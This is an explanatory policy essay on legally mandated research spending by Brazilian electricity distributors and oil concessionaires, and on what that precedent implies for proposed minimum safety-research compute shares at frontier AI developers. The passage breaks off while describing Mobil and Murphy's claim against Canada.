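# Revenue-share research mandates in regulated energy industries, and what differs for AI developers

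## What is a revenue-share research mandate, and why consider one for AI developers?

A revenue-share research mandate is a legal duty on a company to spend a fixed percentage of its revenue on research or pay it into a research fund. Several governments have placed such duties on energy companies. The usual argument is that research takes a long time to produce returns and much of the benefit goes to others, including competitors, so companies left to themselves will do less of it than the public would want. Some researchers and policy groups now propose a similar minimum for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The money or computing power would go to safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Whether the energy precedent supports these proposals depends on why the duty was workable for energy companies and how far those reasons apply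 to AI developers.

A revenue-share research mandate requires that a share of a company's revenue go to research, whereas the legislature can spend a tax paid into the general budget on anything. Brazil's Law 9,991 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000*, 2000) requires electricity distributors to put at least 0.50% of net operating revenue into research. From 2010 to 2012, it also required them to pay the Treasury 0.30% of the same revenue to compensate states and municipalities for lost fuel-tax receipts.

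A research tax credit lowers a company's taxes if it does research, but a company that does none breaks no law. For example, in Brazil's technology industry, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.969* (2019) sets a company's benefit as a multiple of its research investment, up to a ceiling. An older Brazilian rule, *Lei nº 11.077* (2004), is closer to a mandate. Computer companies that wanted certain benefits had to meet a yearly minimum, set at 5%, for research done in Brazil, and had to pay any shortfall, plus 12%, into a state programme for the sector. However, a company could still give up the benefits and owe nothing.

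With a voluntary pledge, the company sets the percentage itself and can change it later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), cites the best-known case in AI. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of keeping very capable AI systems under control. No regulator could enforce that promise.

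### How a regulated electricity distributor works

Norvale Electric, a hypothetical electricity distributor, owns the only wires in its area and delivers power to half a million homes and businesses. A second set of wires would cost almost as much as the first and serve the same customers, so the government allows only one supplier. In return, a public regulator sets or caps Norvale's prices. A company in this position is called a regulated monopoly.

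Norvale holds this position under a concession, a time-limited right that the state grants to run a public service or extract a public resource on stated conditions. Suppose the concession lasts thirty years. Under the contract, Norvale must connect every household that asks, keep power cuts below a limit and open its accounts to the regulator. The government can also add a duty to fund research. If Norvale breaks the terms, it risks a fine and, in a bad enough case, the loss of the concession. Real distributors in Brazil work under this kind of arrangement. According to ANEEL, the national electricity regulator, their concession contracts with the federal government set out their rights and obligations. *Lei nº 9.427* (1996) makes ANEEL responsible for running the tenders in which companies compete for concessions.

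The regulator approves a schedule of prices, called the tariff. To set it, the regulator adds up what Norvale may recover in a year. Suppose running costs come to $240 million and wear on the network to $60 million. Investors have $1 billion invested in the wires, and the regulator allows them a return of 8%, or $80 million. The total is $380 million. Norvale sells 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the average price is 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

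Now the government orders Norvale to spend 1% of its revenue on research, and the regulator accepts this as a legitimate cost. The research money is itself part of the revenue on which the 1% falls, so the new total is the old one divided by 0.99:

$$R = \frac{380}{1 - 0.01} \approx 383.8 \text{ million dollars}$$

Research receives about $3.8 million. The price rises by just under a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays about $2.90 more. Norvale recovers the whole cost from its customers, and its investors still earn their $80 million. The part of a cost that a company recovers by charging its customers more is called its pass-through.

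### Four conditions that made the duty workable

The example depends on four conditions that a government could easily take for granted. The most obvious is that Norvale can pass the cost on to its customers. If the regulator had refused to count research as a cost, the $3.8 million would have come out of investors' returns or maintenance, and Norvale would have had strong reason to fight the rule or relabel ordinary engineering as research.

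The duty also comes with a valuable right. Norvale accepts its obligations because the same contract gives it exclusive rights to its territory for thirty years. Companies that can pass the cost of research on to their customers often hold a valuable right too, but a company can have one without the other. An oil producer that sells at the world price cannot charge its buyers extra for research, but its licence to drill may be worth so much that it accepts the duty anyway.

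Norvale also cannot avoid a new obligation by moving its business abroad, because its poles, its cables and its customers' homes are all fixed in place under one state's jurisdiction.

The last condition concerns measuring the levy base, which is the quantity the percentage applies to, such as revenue, profit or research spending. Norvale's levy base is its revenue, which the regulator already has to audit to set the tariff, so checking that the company owes $3.8 million takes one multiplication. Audited revenue does not help with the harder task of checking that the company spent the money on real research.

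### What a frontier AI developer does with its computing power

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its main input is compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, which engineers measure in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Compute requires specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to its stock-market filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

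An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, and training is how the developer finds good values for them. The developer feeds the model huge quantities of text and practice tasks. A program scores each output, and the numbers are adjusted slightly so that the next output will score better. This takes many thousands of chips weeks or months. Once training ends, the developer can run the model for customers, which engineers call inference. The chips then calculate an answer to each question without changing the numbers. The developer pays for training before the model has earned anything, while the cost of running it grows with every question customers ask.

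Developers also use compute for capability research and safety research. Capability research aims to make AI systems more powerful, for example by testing better training methods. Safety research includes testing whether a model will deceive its users, studying what goes on inside it, and building monitors to catch it misbehaving. Safety research can need a lot of chips, because an experiment on a large model requires running the model, and often retraining it, many times. Some projects serve both purposes, so the two categories overlap.

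Gan's paper on allocation treats the developer's choice as a simple budget. If *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for customers, then

$$x + s + i = 1$$

and any increase in *s* has to come out of *x* or *i*. The practical question is whether chips really can move between uses. Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal work, and it adds that demand has historically exceeded what it has. It also warns investors that leased or dedicated equipment may turn out to be poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. So the budget describes planning over a year or two better than it describes any given week. There is a good deal of research to draw on, in any case: by Gan's account, at least 73% of one frontier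 developer's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers.

### Why the proposals are for a common minimum

The case for requiring AI developers to do a minimum amount of safety research is that a developer that voluntarily does more of it alone loses customers to rivals, who keep their chips on capability research and release better models sooner. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would set the legal minimum at about 5% of compute at first and later raise it to about 25%.

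Some people in the AI industry say that no company can slow development alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing by itself (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). By September, executives were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but considers other measures to slow development worthwhile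 only if the whole industry adopts them. These statements deserve some caution, because the belief that no company can slow down alone is also convenient for the companies.

A formal version of the argument gives a sense of the sizes involved. In a second paper, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that race through a period of rapid progress, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each wants to arrive early, because early arrival improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Each also adds to a shared danger of catastrophe, but counts only its own part of the loss. Gan asks how much safer an extra month of delay must make the world before a developer will accept it. For *N* racing developers the answer is

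$$Nr + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how strongly the prize favours early arrival, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to win. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3% a month (a reduction of 0.083 in the total danger added up over the period). Under a common rule the threshold is *r* alone, 0.25%, because when everyone slows together nobody loses ground. Nearly all of the difference comes from the contest for the prize.

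In the same model, a developer that cuts its capability research from 50% of compute to 25% arrives in 22.1 months instead of 18. If its two rivals carry on as before, then under Gan's formula for the prize, its chance of winning falls from one in three to about 27%. A shift of only five percentage points would delay it by less than three weeks and lower its chance of winning by about one point. The competitive argument for a common rule is therefore much weaker for a small safety share than for a large one. These figures are all illustrative. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed race, and did not measure it in any market.

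In Gan's model, requiring the same minimum safety share of every developer reduces risk much less than a common limit on capability research. A 25% safety share for all three developers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while the limit lowers it to 6%. The safety share does less because developers shift compute from serving customers to capability research, which rises from 50% to 75% of the total. The model leaves out income from customers, which real developers need, so it probably exaggerates how much compute they would shift. Still, a rule that fixes the safety share but not the rest of the budget encourages this response.

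Other work tests the premise that competitors cannot restrain themselves. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), evenly matched firms can both pause without government involvement, as long as their technology is not too far beyond what is safe. An all-out race is also possible in the model, even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of human players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and players who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. This fits the developers' account of themselves, though a player in a laboratory game has far less at stake than a company and no safety staff to object.

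Some proposals stop short of a mandate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that developers have some profit motive to build safe systems, but that this motive is unlikely to survive fierce competition. It recommends that they coordinate their safety research. The think tank IFP prefers incentives. If automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, IFP says policy should encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing models. One of its tests for any such policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies. A minimum that applies to every developer meets that test more easily than a pledge, which disadvantages only the companies that make and keep it.

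As of December 2026, no known law in any country requires AI developers to devote a minimum share of revenue or compute to safety research. Legislatures have preferred lighter duties. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS looked at US state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. California's SB 53 refers to both revenue and compute, but only as thresholds that decide which companies it covers (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). The US Senate draft described in September centres on a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety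 controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and Gan notes that it leaves each developer free to choose how much of its compute goes to capability research.

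## How did regulated prices pass the cost of research to customers?

Brazilian electricity customers pay for the research that Law 9,991 requires their distributors to fund, because the regulator, ANEEL, includes it in the costs that the tariff must cover. The distributor collects the money and spends or passes on the same amount, so its profit does not change. In a market without a price regulator, customers, investors or both could bear the cost of the same requirement.

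### What Law 9,991 requires

The law sets rates by type of company. In the text the Câmara dos Deputados publishes, with amendments up to November 2025, a distributor must put at least 0.50% of its net operating revenue into research and at least another 0.50% into programmes that help customers use electricity more efficiently. A transmission company, which carries power over long distances to the distributors, must put at least 1% into research. Many generators also owe 1%, although they sell under different conditions. Cooperatives that distribute less than 500 gigawatt-hours a year are exempt.

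A company spends only 40% of its research money on its own projects, under ANEEL's rules. It pays another 40% into the national fund for science and technology (FNDCT) and 20% to the Ministry of Mines and Energy for planning studies. A distributor with net revenue of 1 billion reais owes 5 million reais for research, of which 2 million goes to the fund, 1 million to the ministry and 2 million to its own projects.

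According to TCU's *Relatório de Auditoria*, a 2021 report on the programme by Brazil's federal audit court, companies calculate their net revenue under ANEEL's accounting manual for the sector. This base includes what customers pay for electricity that the distributor only buys and resells. It also includes the temporary surcharges added to bills when electricity becomes expensive to generate, as ANEEL (2026) explains in a technical note on the tariffs of Energisa Paraíba, a distributor in north-eastern Brazil. A drought that depletes the hydroelectric reservoirs can therefore increase the research budget without any decision that the country needs more research.

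### From the research duty to the electricity bill

ANEEL's note divides the revenue that a distributor may collect, before taxes, into two parts:

$$\text{required revenue} = \text{Parcela A} + \text{Parcela B}$$

Parcela A covers the electricity the distributor buys, its use of the transmission network, bills that customers are unlikely to pay, and sector charges, which are costs that government policy imposes. Parcela B covers the efficient cost of running and financing the distributor's own network. The research duty is one of the sector charges in Parcela A. ANEEL notes that these charges bring the distributor no gain in revenue.

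To turn required revenue into a price, a regulator divides it by expected sales. In Brazil the estimate comes from the twelve months before the adjustment. Suppose that a distributor sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year and that everything except research costs R$990 million, including a return of R$80 million for investors. The government then introduces a research levy of 1% of revenue. As with Norvale, the levy is itself part of the revenue on which it falls, so required revenue is

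$$R = \frac{990}{1-0.01} = 1{,}000$$

The levy is R$10 million. If the regulator had added 1% to the old total, it would have allowed R$999.9 million and left the company about R$0.1 million short.

| R$ million a year | No levy | Levy in the tariff | Levy left out of the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 990 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Running costs and wear | 910 | 910 | 910 |
| Research levy | 0 | 10 | 9.9 |
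| Left for investors | 80 | 80 | 70.1 |
| Price per kilowatt-hour (centavos) | 49.5 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

If the regulator includes the levy in the price, customers pay half a centavo more per kilowatt-hour and investors' returns don't change. If the regulator leaves it out, investors lose about 12% of their return, because this company keeps only eight centavos of profit from each real it collects, and a levy of 1% of revenue would take one of them.

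Estimates of sales are never exact, so ANEEL corrects them afterwards. It compares what the distributor billed each month for each item in Parcela A with what the previous tariff allowed. The next tariff returns or recovers the difference, with interest. ANEEL calls this neutrality. Fernandes, Macedo and Rodrigues (2022) likewise describe Parcela A as costs outside the company's control that tariffs cover in full, and Parcela B as the part that managers can influence.

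Each customer pays only a small amount for research. Energisa Paraíba serves about 1.94 million connections and bills about R$3.62 billion a year. If its net operating revenue is close to that figure, its research duty is about R$18 million a year, or R$9 per connection. The tariff adjustment of August 2026 raised its customers' prices by an average of 13.57%, mostly for reasons unrelated to research. A charge this small is unlikely to cause much protest, which helps explain why it has lasted, and few customers have a reason to ask what they get for it.

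Transmission companies have no household customers, but households still pay their costs indirectly. ANEEL sets the annual revenue each company may earn, and distributors pay it through network charges, which are included in the distributors' Parcela A. TCU treats the research money of distributors, transmission companies and generators as coming from consumer tariffs. US gas pipelines similarly once collected a research surcharge through their regulated rates.

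### Who bears a levy when no regulator sets the price

In an ordinary market, a seller can recover a levy only if buyers accept a higher price. Take a competitive industry in which every firm owes a levy of *τ* on each unit it sells. Customers pay *p*, firms keep *p* − *τ*, and the market settles where the quantity demanded equals the quantity supplied:

$$D(p) = S(p-\tau)$$

If the levy rises by a small amount *dτ*, the price has to change by an amount *dp* that keeps the two sides equal, which means that *D′dp* = *S′*(*dp* − *dτ*). Solving for the price change and rewriting the slopes as elasticities gives the pass-through:

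$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = \frac{\varepsilon_S}{\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_D}$$

Here *ε<sub>S</sub>* is the percentage by which supply grows when sellers receive 1% more, and *ε<sub>D</sub>* is the percentage by which demand falls when buyers pay 1% more. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, customers bear three quarters of the levy. The side of the market that responds more to price bears less of it. Firms that can expand or shrink at a constant cost per unit pass on the whole levy. Owners of a fixed supply can't pass on any of it, because they will sell the same quantity at any price.

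The regulator gives a monopoly the same recovery that a competitive industry with constant unit costs would eventually reach, provided that all the competitors owed the levy. If each unit costs *c* to supply, including a normal return for investors, and every firm owes a fraction *t* of its revenue, then the firms stay in business only if the price *p* satisfies (1 − *t*)*p* = *c*. The price becomes *c*/(1 − *t*), the formula that turned 990 into 1,000.

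An unregulated monopolist recovers less. Let its customers buy *Q* units at a price of *a* − *Q*, and let each unit cost *c*. With a levy of *τ* per unit, its profit is (*a* − *Q* − *c* − *τ*)*Q*. Profit is highest when

$$Q = \frac{a-c-\tau}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{a+c+\tau}{2}$$

so the price rises by half the levy. The monopolist had already raised its price to the point where a further increase would lose too many sales, and the levy moves that point only part of the way. A regulated monopoly can recover everything because the regulator holds its price well below the level a free monopolist would choose. Most customers will pay a little more for electricity before they cut their use by much.

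A monopolist may pass on a much smaller share of a levy on revenue than of a levy on each unit. Suppose that *a* is $10 and *c* is $2, so the monopolist charges $6. A levy of $1 per unit raises the price to $6.50, so customers bear half of it. Under a levy of 1% of revenue, the monopolist keeps 99% of each sale, so it sets the price it would choose if its unit cost were *c*/0.99. The price rises by about one cent, while the company owes about six cents on each unit, so customers bear about a sixth of the levy. If an extra unit cost nothing to supply, they would bear none of it, because the price that maximizes revenue also maximizes 99% of revenue. A monopolist whose product is expensive to develop but cheap to copy would pay almost the whole levy out of its own profit.

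If one firm owes the levy and its identical rivals do not, it cannot pass any of the levy on, because its customers would leave if it charged more. If competition has already pushed prices down to cost, the firm cannot absorb the levy either, and it eventually closes or moves somewhere the rule does not apply. Real rivals are seldom identical, so a firm with loyal customers might recover a little. Norvale, the hypothetical distributor, does not face this problem because its customers cannot switch to another distributor.

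### What a price cap changes between tariff reviews

ANEEL does not examine all of a distributor's costs every year. It does so in a periodic review. In between, Parcela B follows a formula that works as a price cap. Leaving aside changes in sales, the formula is

$$B_{\text{new}} = B_{\text{old}} \times (1 + \text{inflation} - X)$$

where *X*, which ANEEL calls Factor X, passes expected gains in productivity to customers. In Energisa Paraíba's 2026 adjustment, inflation was 4.72% and Factor X was 2.17%, so the formula alone raised this part of the tariff by about 2.55%. A distributor that cuts its costs faster than the formula assumes keeps the savings until the next review.

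The review then resets the allowance. In June 2026, ANEEL (2026) compared the operating costs of Energisa Minas Rio, a distributor based in Minas Gerais with about 621,000 connections, with those of other distributors. The existing tariff allowed more than the range ANEEL considers efficient, so ANEEL set the allowance to fall by no more than 5% a year. It also recalculated the return on the company's investments, which had grown since the last review.

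A research duty is safer for investors outside the cap than inside it. Brazil's duty is in Parcela A, outside the cap, and ANEEL updates it every year. If it were in Parcela B and the government introduced it just after a review, the price would not rise to cover it until the next review. The company in the table would lose R$9.9 million a year, or almost R$40 million over four years.

The cap also affects voluntary research, because a company keeps the savings only until the next price review. Suppose a distributor could spend R$10 million on a project that would cut running costs by R$3 million a year for twenty years. With four years left before the review, it would keep R$12 million in savings and would probably go ahead. With two years left, it would keep only R$6 million and decline, even though the project would eventually save R$60 million. A capped company therefore has good reason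 to look for quick savings and much less reason to pay for research with a distant return. This is an argument for a mandate, which funds work that the cap discourages.

However, capping ordinary costs while allowing full recovery of research costs gives companies an incentive to classify ordinary costs as research, and a tighter cap strengthens that incentive. When a distributor improves its billing system, for example, the cost normally belongs in Parcela B, and the company bears it until the next review. If the company can describe the improvement as research, customers pay for it through Parcela A, while the company keeps any savings in Parcela B.

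### Does automatic recovery remove the reason to spend well?

Critics of such mandates object that a company has little reason to choose research carefully if its customers will pay whether the research succeeds or fails. Managers may pick projects that help their own company or are easy to document, and customers cannot refuse the charge or switch to another supplier. Because the tariff limits the charge to a percentage of revenue, the company cannot inflate the bill by spending more on research, but this limit does not improve the quality of the research.

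TCU found some evidence that companies used the programme for their own internal problems, as critics would expect from a cap combined with full recovery. Its auditors listed ten projects whose titles suggested that they solved only such problems, including an automatic update of a customer register, a remote call centre, a single sign-on system and a more efficient cooling tower for one power station. The auditors also cited a study from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, which found that companies gave priority to internal, short-term problems. The list is weak evidence of how common the problem was, because the auditors judged these projects by title alone and the programme had about 6,000 projects. They did not consider the projects illegal.

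Companies were also slow to spend the money. At the end of 2019 they held R$3.1 billion in unspent research funds, including R$1.7 billion that was overdue. Most of the backlog began before 2011. Between 2011 and 2019 the companies spent R$5.2 billion on their own projects, more than the R$4.8 billion that fell due, but interest at Brazil's benchmark rate kept adding to the old balance. In effect, customers had lent the companies money at that rate. A 2016 rule made companies liable to penalties if their balance exceeded two years' worth of their obligation, but the total was still rising three years later.

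ANEEL can penalise companies for bad research spending. After a project ends, ANEEL's staff score it from 1 to 5 for originality, applicability, relevance and reasonable cost. If the overall score is below 3, ANEEL refuses to recognise some of the spending, and the company still owes that amount to research. A company that expects a strict and prompt assessment therefore has a reason to choose projects well, even though its customers supply the money.

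ANEEL's assessments were slow and hard to enforce. In TCU's sample, ANEEL took an average of 891 days to assess a project, though the limit was 120, and one company waited from November 2013 to May 2020. Twelve staff members ran both the research and energy-efficiency programmes, and they tracked the research projects in a spreadsheet. In 14 cases ANEEL had refused to recognise spending, but the auditors could not find out how the money had returned to the research account. A manager has little reason to reject a convenient project if the penalty comes years later and the company may never return the money.

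The audit's figures suggest that the companies used a larger proportion of their research money as intended than the government did. A TCU summary puts the total due for research between 2011 and 2019 at R$14.6 billion. The auditors calculated that companies spent about 63% of their own share, counting the old backlog as part of what they owed. Less than 3% of the money that went to the ministry and the national fund reached electricity research. (The yearly figures in the auditors' tables add up to slightly more, but still under 4%.) The government used nearly all of the ministry's share to improve the federal budget balance. More than half of the fund's share paid for other science programmes, so some of it supported research, but not the electricity research that customers were paying for.

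The auditors objected that using the money to pay public debt turned a charge for the electricity sector into a kind of tax. They did not call the practice unlawful, because budget rules allowed it. In Brazil, the public funds were even less successful than the companies at getting the money to its stated purpose. This is a warning for anyone designing a mandate, because letting a public fund choose the projects is the most obvious remedy for weak company incentives.

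It is harder to establish whether the research was worth its cost. ANEEL told the auditors that about 10,000 researchers had taken part over twelve years and produced some 4,900 papers and 345 applications to register intellectual property. These figures show that a good deal of research took place, but not how much it saved customers or how much of it companies would have done anyway. ANEEL had only two indicators of the programme's performance, the number of finished projects that had produced something in use and the number of projects close to the market.

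TCU praised ANEEL's strategic calls, which invited companies to work on problems that mattered to the whole sector. ANEEL has since revised its rules, and the version in Brazil's official gazette, the Diário Oficial da União (2023), provides for an assessment of each company's whole research portfolio and has a separate module on public access to results. Assessing whole portfolios should take fewer decisions than judging thousands of projects one by one, and it lets companies try projects that may fail. It will improve incentives only if ANEEL completes the assessments on time and acts on them.

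Even with better assessment, customers would be paying for research they did not choose. The usual defence is that they benefit from a better electricity system and that an elected legislature imposed the charge, as it imposes taxes. That defence is stronger when the money goes to electricity research than when it goes to the general budget. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government ordered companies to use part of their unspent research and energy-efficiency balances to hold down tariffs, and ANEEL scheduled transfers of R$1.75 billion from those balances for 2021.

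## What hold did the state have over energy companies?

An oil company cannot pass a research levy on to its customers the way a Brazilian electricity distributor does through its tariff. Crude oil sells at a world price, so a refinery facing a surcharge on Brazilian oil would buy from another country. Oil companies still sign contracts that require them to fund research, because the Brazilian government owns the oil and makes the funding a condition of extracting it. Once they have invested, they also cannot move the oilfield out of the regulator's reach.

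### The research clause in Brazil's oil contracts

Legal 500's *Brazil Energy Oil Gas* explains that Brazil's constitution gives the federal government ownership of the country's oil and gas reserves. Companies bid for concessions to explore and produce in a defined area, and ANP, the national oil and gas regulator, publishes the model contract. Under the 2026 version, the company bears every cost and risk and gets nothing back if it finds no oil. If it finds a field worth developing, it may produce for 27 years, with possible extensions. The government keeps ownership of the deposit, and the company owns only the oil that reaches the official measuring point.

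The company pays for this right with a signature bonus before it signs and royalties once it produces. For some fields, it also owes the government an extra share called the special participation. TB Petroleum's *ANP initiates consultation on revision of the technical regulation of the RD&I* describes these as fields with high production, high profitability or both.

The research duty applies only to fields on which a company owes that extra share, the special participation. If the company owes it for any quarter of the year, it must spend the equivalent of 1% of the field's gross production revenue on research, development and innovation by 30 June of the following year.

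The contract also requires the company to spend 30% to 40% of the money at ANP-accredited universities or research institutes, and another 30% to 40% on innovation at Brazilian companies. It can spend the rest in its own laboratories in Brazil. If a field has gross revenue of R$10 billion, the company owes R$100 million. It must spend at least R$30 million of that at universities and institutes, and can spend at most R$40 million in-house. None of the money has to pass through a public fund, so the Treasury cannot withhold it the way it withheld most of the ministry's share of the electricity money.

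The clause has lasted, and a 2008 model contract in ResourceContracts, an online database of oil and mining agreements, has the same rate and trigger. Lopes, Silva Neto and Costa, in *A Cláusula Compulsória de PD&I da ANP como Instrumento Estratégico*, put the investment the clause has mobilised at more than R$34.4 billion. That total includes any research the companies would have done anyway, so the clause's effect is smaller.

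### Why the duty applies only to the best fields

Gross revenue is a poor guide to what a company can afford. Suppose two fields each bring in R$1 billion a year from oil sales. After all costs and payments to the government, the young field makes a profit of R$300 million and the old one makes R$15 million. A levy of 1% of revenue costs each owner R$10 million, about 3% of the young field's profit but two thirds of the old field's. After one more bad year, the owner might close the old field with usable oil still in the ground.

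Resource rent is the profit from a natural resource beyond what investors need to make a project worthwhile. A levy that takes only part of this rent should not deter investment, because the remaining profit is still enough. Special participation is a rough sign that a field earns rent, so tying the research duty to it works as a test of ability to pay. ANP can already audit the figures behind the government's share, so it does not need to investigate each field's finances separately. When an ageing field stops owing special participation, the research duty stops too. The contract similarly lets ANP cut royalties to as little as 5% to keep a field producing for longer.

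The test is imprecise, however, because a field with high output can qualify even if its costs are also high and it earns little rent. The 1% also applies to all of a qualifying field's revenue, so a field with revenue of R$2 billion that just crosses the threshold goes from owing nothing to owing R$20 million.

Brazil uses this trigger only in concession contracts. According to TB Petroleum, companies with production-sharing contracts owe 1% of gross revenue from the fields covered, or 0.5% under an arrangement called onerous assignment. Production sharing applies in the Pre-Salt Polygon, an offshore area with very large deposits, where a test for rich fields would probably exclude few fields.

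### Who pays when bidders expect the duty

A company that knows about the research duty before an auction can offer less for the concession. Suppose that several companies are bidding for the same area and agree on its prospects. Exploration will cost R$500 million, and there is a one-in-four chance of finding a large field. In today's money, the field would produce oil worth R$20 billion. It would cost R$12 billion to develop and run, including the return that investors need, and the company would pay the government R$4.8 billion in royalties and special participation. Competition pushes the signature bonus up to the point where the winner expects only a normal return:

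$$b = q\,[(1-t)V - C - G] - E$$

Here *b* is the bonus, *q* the chance of finding the field, *t* the research rate, *V* the field's revenue, *C* its costs, *G* the government's other shares and *E* the cost of exploration. Without a research duty, the winner bids R$300 million, which is a quarter of R$3.2 billion, minus R$500 million for exploration. With a 1% duty, it would owe R$200 million if it found the field. The chance of that is one in four, so it bids R$50 million less.

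| R$ million, in today's money | No duty | Duty known before the auction | Duty added after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bonus | 300 | 250 | 300 |
| Research duty if the company finds the field | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Company's gain if it finds the field | 2,400 | 2,250 | 2,200 |
| Company's loss if it finds nothing | 800 | 750 | 800 |
| Company's average result, beyond a normal return | 0 | 0 | −50 |

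If bidders know about the duty, the company expects the same return as before. The government gives up R$50 million of bonus and can expect, on average, R$50 million of research in return. In effect, the public pays for the research by accepting a lower price for its oil.

A company may lower its bid by less than the full cost of the duty. If it would have done 40% of the research anyway, the duty costs it only R$30 million on average, and it lowers its bid by that much. If only one company wants the area and the government has set a minimum bonus of R$100 million, the company pays R$100 million with or without the duty, and the cost of the research comes out of its profit.

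The duty can also deter bidders. If the area were worth only R$30 million to them without the duty, they would expect to lose money with it. Nobody would bid, and the government would lose the research, the bonus and any later royalties. The trigger reduces this risk, because bidders who expect to find only small fields do not expect the duty to apply.

These figures are invented. The effect would be hard to measure in real auctions because bids also depend on the oil price and each company's view of the geology, and differences in either could easily hide a change of this size.

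A government could instead take the full R$300 million and pay for research from its budget, but a future legislature might spend the money on something else. The clause commits the company to fund research for as long as the field qualifies. Its disadvantage is that a lower bonus does not appear as spending in any budget, so no minister has to defend the cost each year.

### When the duty comes after the investment

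A company that has already paid its bonus cannot lower its bid. In the last column of the table, the government adds a research duty only after the auction, once the company has found the field, so the company bears the whole R$200 million. An electricity regulator could compensate the company by raising the tariff, but an oil regulator does not control the price of oil.

The company will probably pay anyway. Suppose that R$8 billion of the field's R$12 billion in costs went into wells and equipment before production began. The company cannot get that money back by leaving. If it stays, it earns R$20 billion in revenue and spends R$4 billion on running costs and R$4.8 billion on payments to the government. If it leaves, it gives up about R$11 billion to avoid a duty of R$200 million. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side can demand better terms once the other has made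 an investment it cannot reverse.

The government may pay for this at its next auction. If bidders think there is an even chance that it will add another 1%, each will lower its bid by R$25 million to cover the risk. The government loses that money even if it never adds the duty. A government that plans many auctions therefore has good reason to state the duty in advance.

Writing the rate into the contract gives companies some protection, but the contract does not set everything that affects their costs. It leaves the detailed reporting rules to legislation and makes companies liable for other charges imposed by law. A separate ANP resolution from 2023 sets out how companies can meet the research duty, and in July 2025 ANP prepared a technical note on gathering views on revising it (ANP, 2025). If the new version counted fewer activities as research, the duty could become more expensive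 under existing contracts even though the rate stayed at 1%.

### Why it matters that an oilfield cannot move

Oil companies operate worldwide and can move some equipment, such as floating platforms, to another country, but they can't move an oilfield. Under the Brazilian contract, a company that wants to stop producing must ask ANP at least 180 days in advance and keep producing until the contract ends, unless ANP allows it to stop. It must return the field without compensation and remains responsible for dismantling its installations.

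ANP can also monitor the company while it holds the concession. The company takes ownership of the oil at the measuring point, so the government has a physical place to count what leaves the field. Government auditors may examine ten years of the company's books and contracts. The company also needs ANP's approval to sell its share of the concession, and it must normally be meeting its obligations under the contract to get that approval.

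If a company breaks the contract, ANP must normally give it at least 90 days to fix the breach. A company that doesn't fix it normally gets another 90 days to ask for permission to transfer its share to someone else. After that, ANP can end the contract without compensating the company. In the example, a company that refused to spend R$200 million on research would risk losing a field that is worth about R$11 billion to it.

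That threat is less credible for a small breach. If ANP closed a productive field over a late research project, the government would lose royalties until another company took over. The contract therefore also allows lesser sanctions, which are more likely in an ordinary dispute about whether a project counts as research.

The state has similar power over an electricity distributor such as Norvale, whose grid cannot move either. An AI developer holds no such concession, so a government would need something else to withhold.

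Even in energy, this power is strongest over investments that companies have already made. A company that dislikes Brazil's terms can bid in another country next time. Research, unlike an oilfield, can also move abroad, since a laboratory in Texas can study rock samples from Brazil. Governments that want the research done at home therefore tend to add a rule about where the money must be spent, and in Canada that rule proved expensive.

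### Mobil and Murphy's claim against Canada

Hibernia and Terra Nova are oil projects off Newfoundland, in eastern Canada. Two US companies, Mobil and Murphy Oil, invested in both. The regulator, now called the Canada-Newfoundland and Labrador Offshore Petroleum Board, had approved a benefits plan for each project, describing what the project would do for the local economy. The plans included research but didn't specify how much to spend on it.

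In November 2004, the Board issued guidelines requiring operators to spend a percentage of their revenue on research, education and training in the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. According to the Government of Canada's *NAFTA* case summary, the Board made compliance a condition of both projects' authorisations to produce oil and applied the rule from April 2004. The companies had already invested under the older, vaguer commitments and could no longer offer less.

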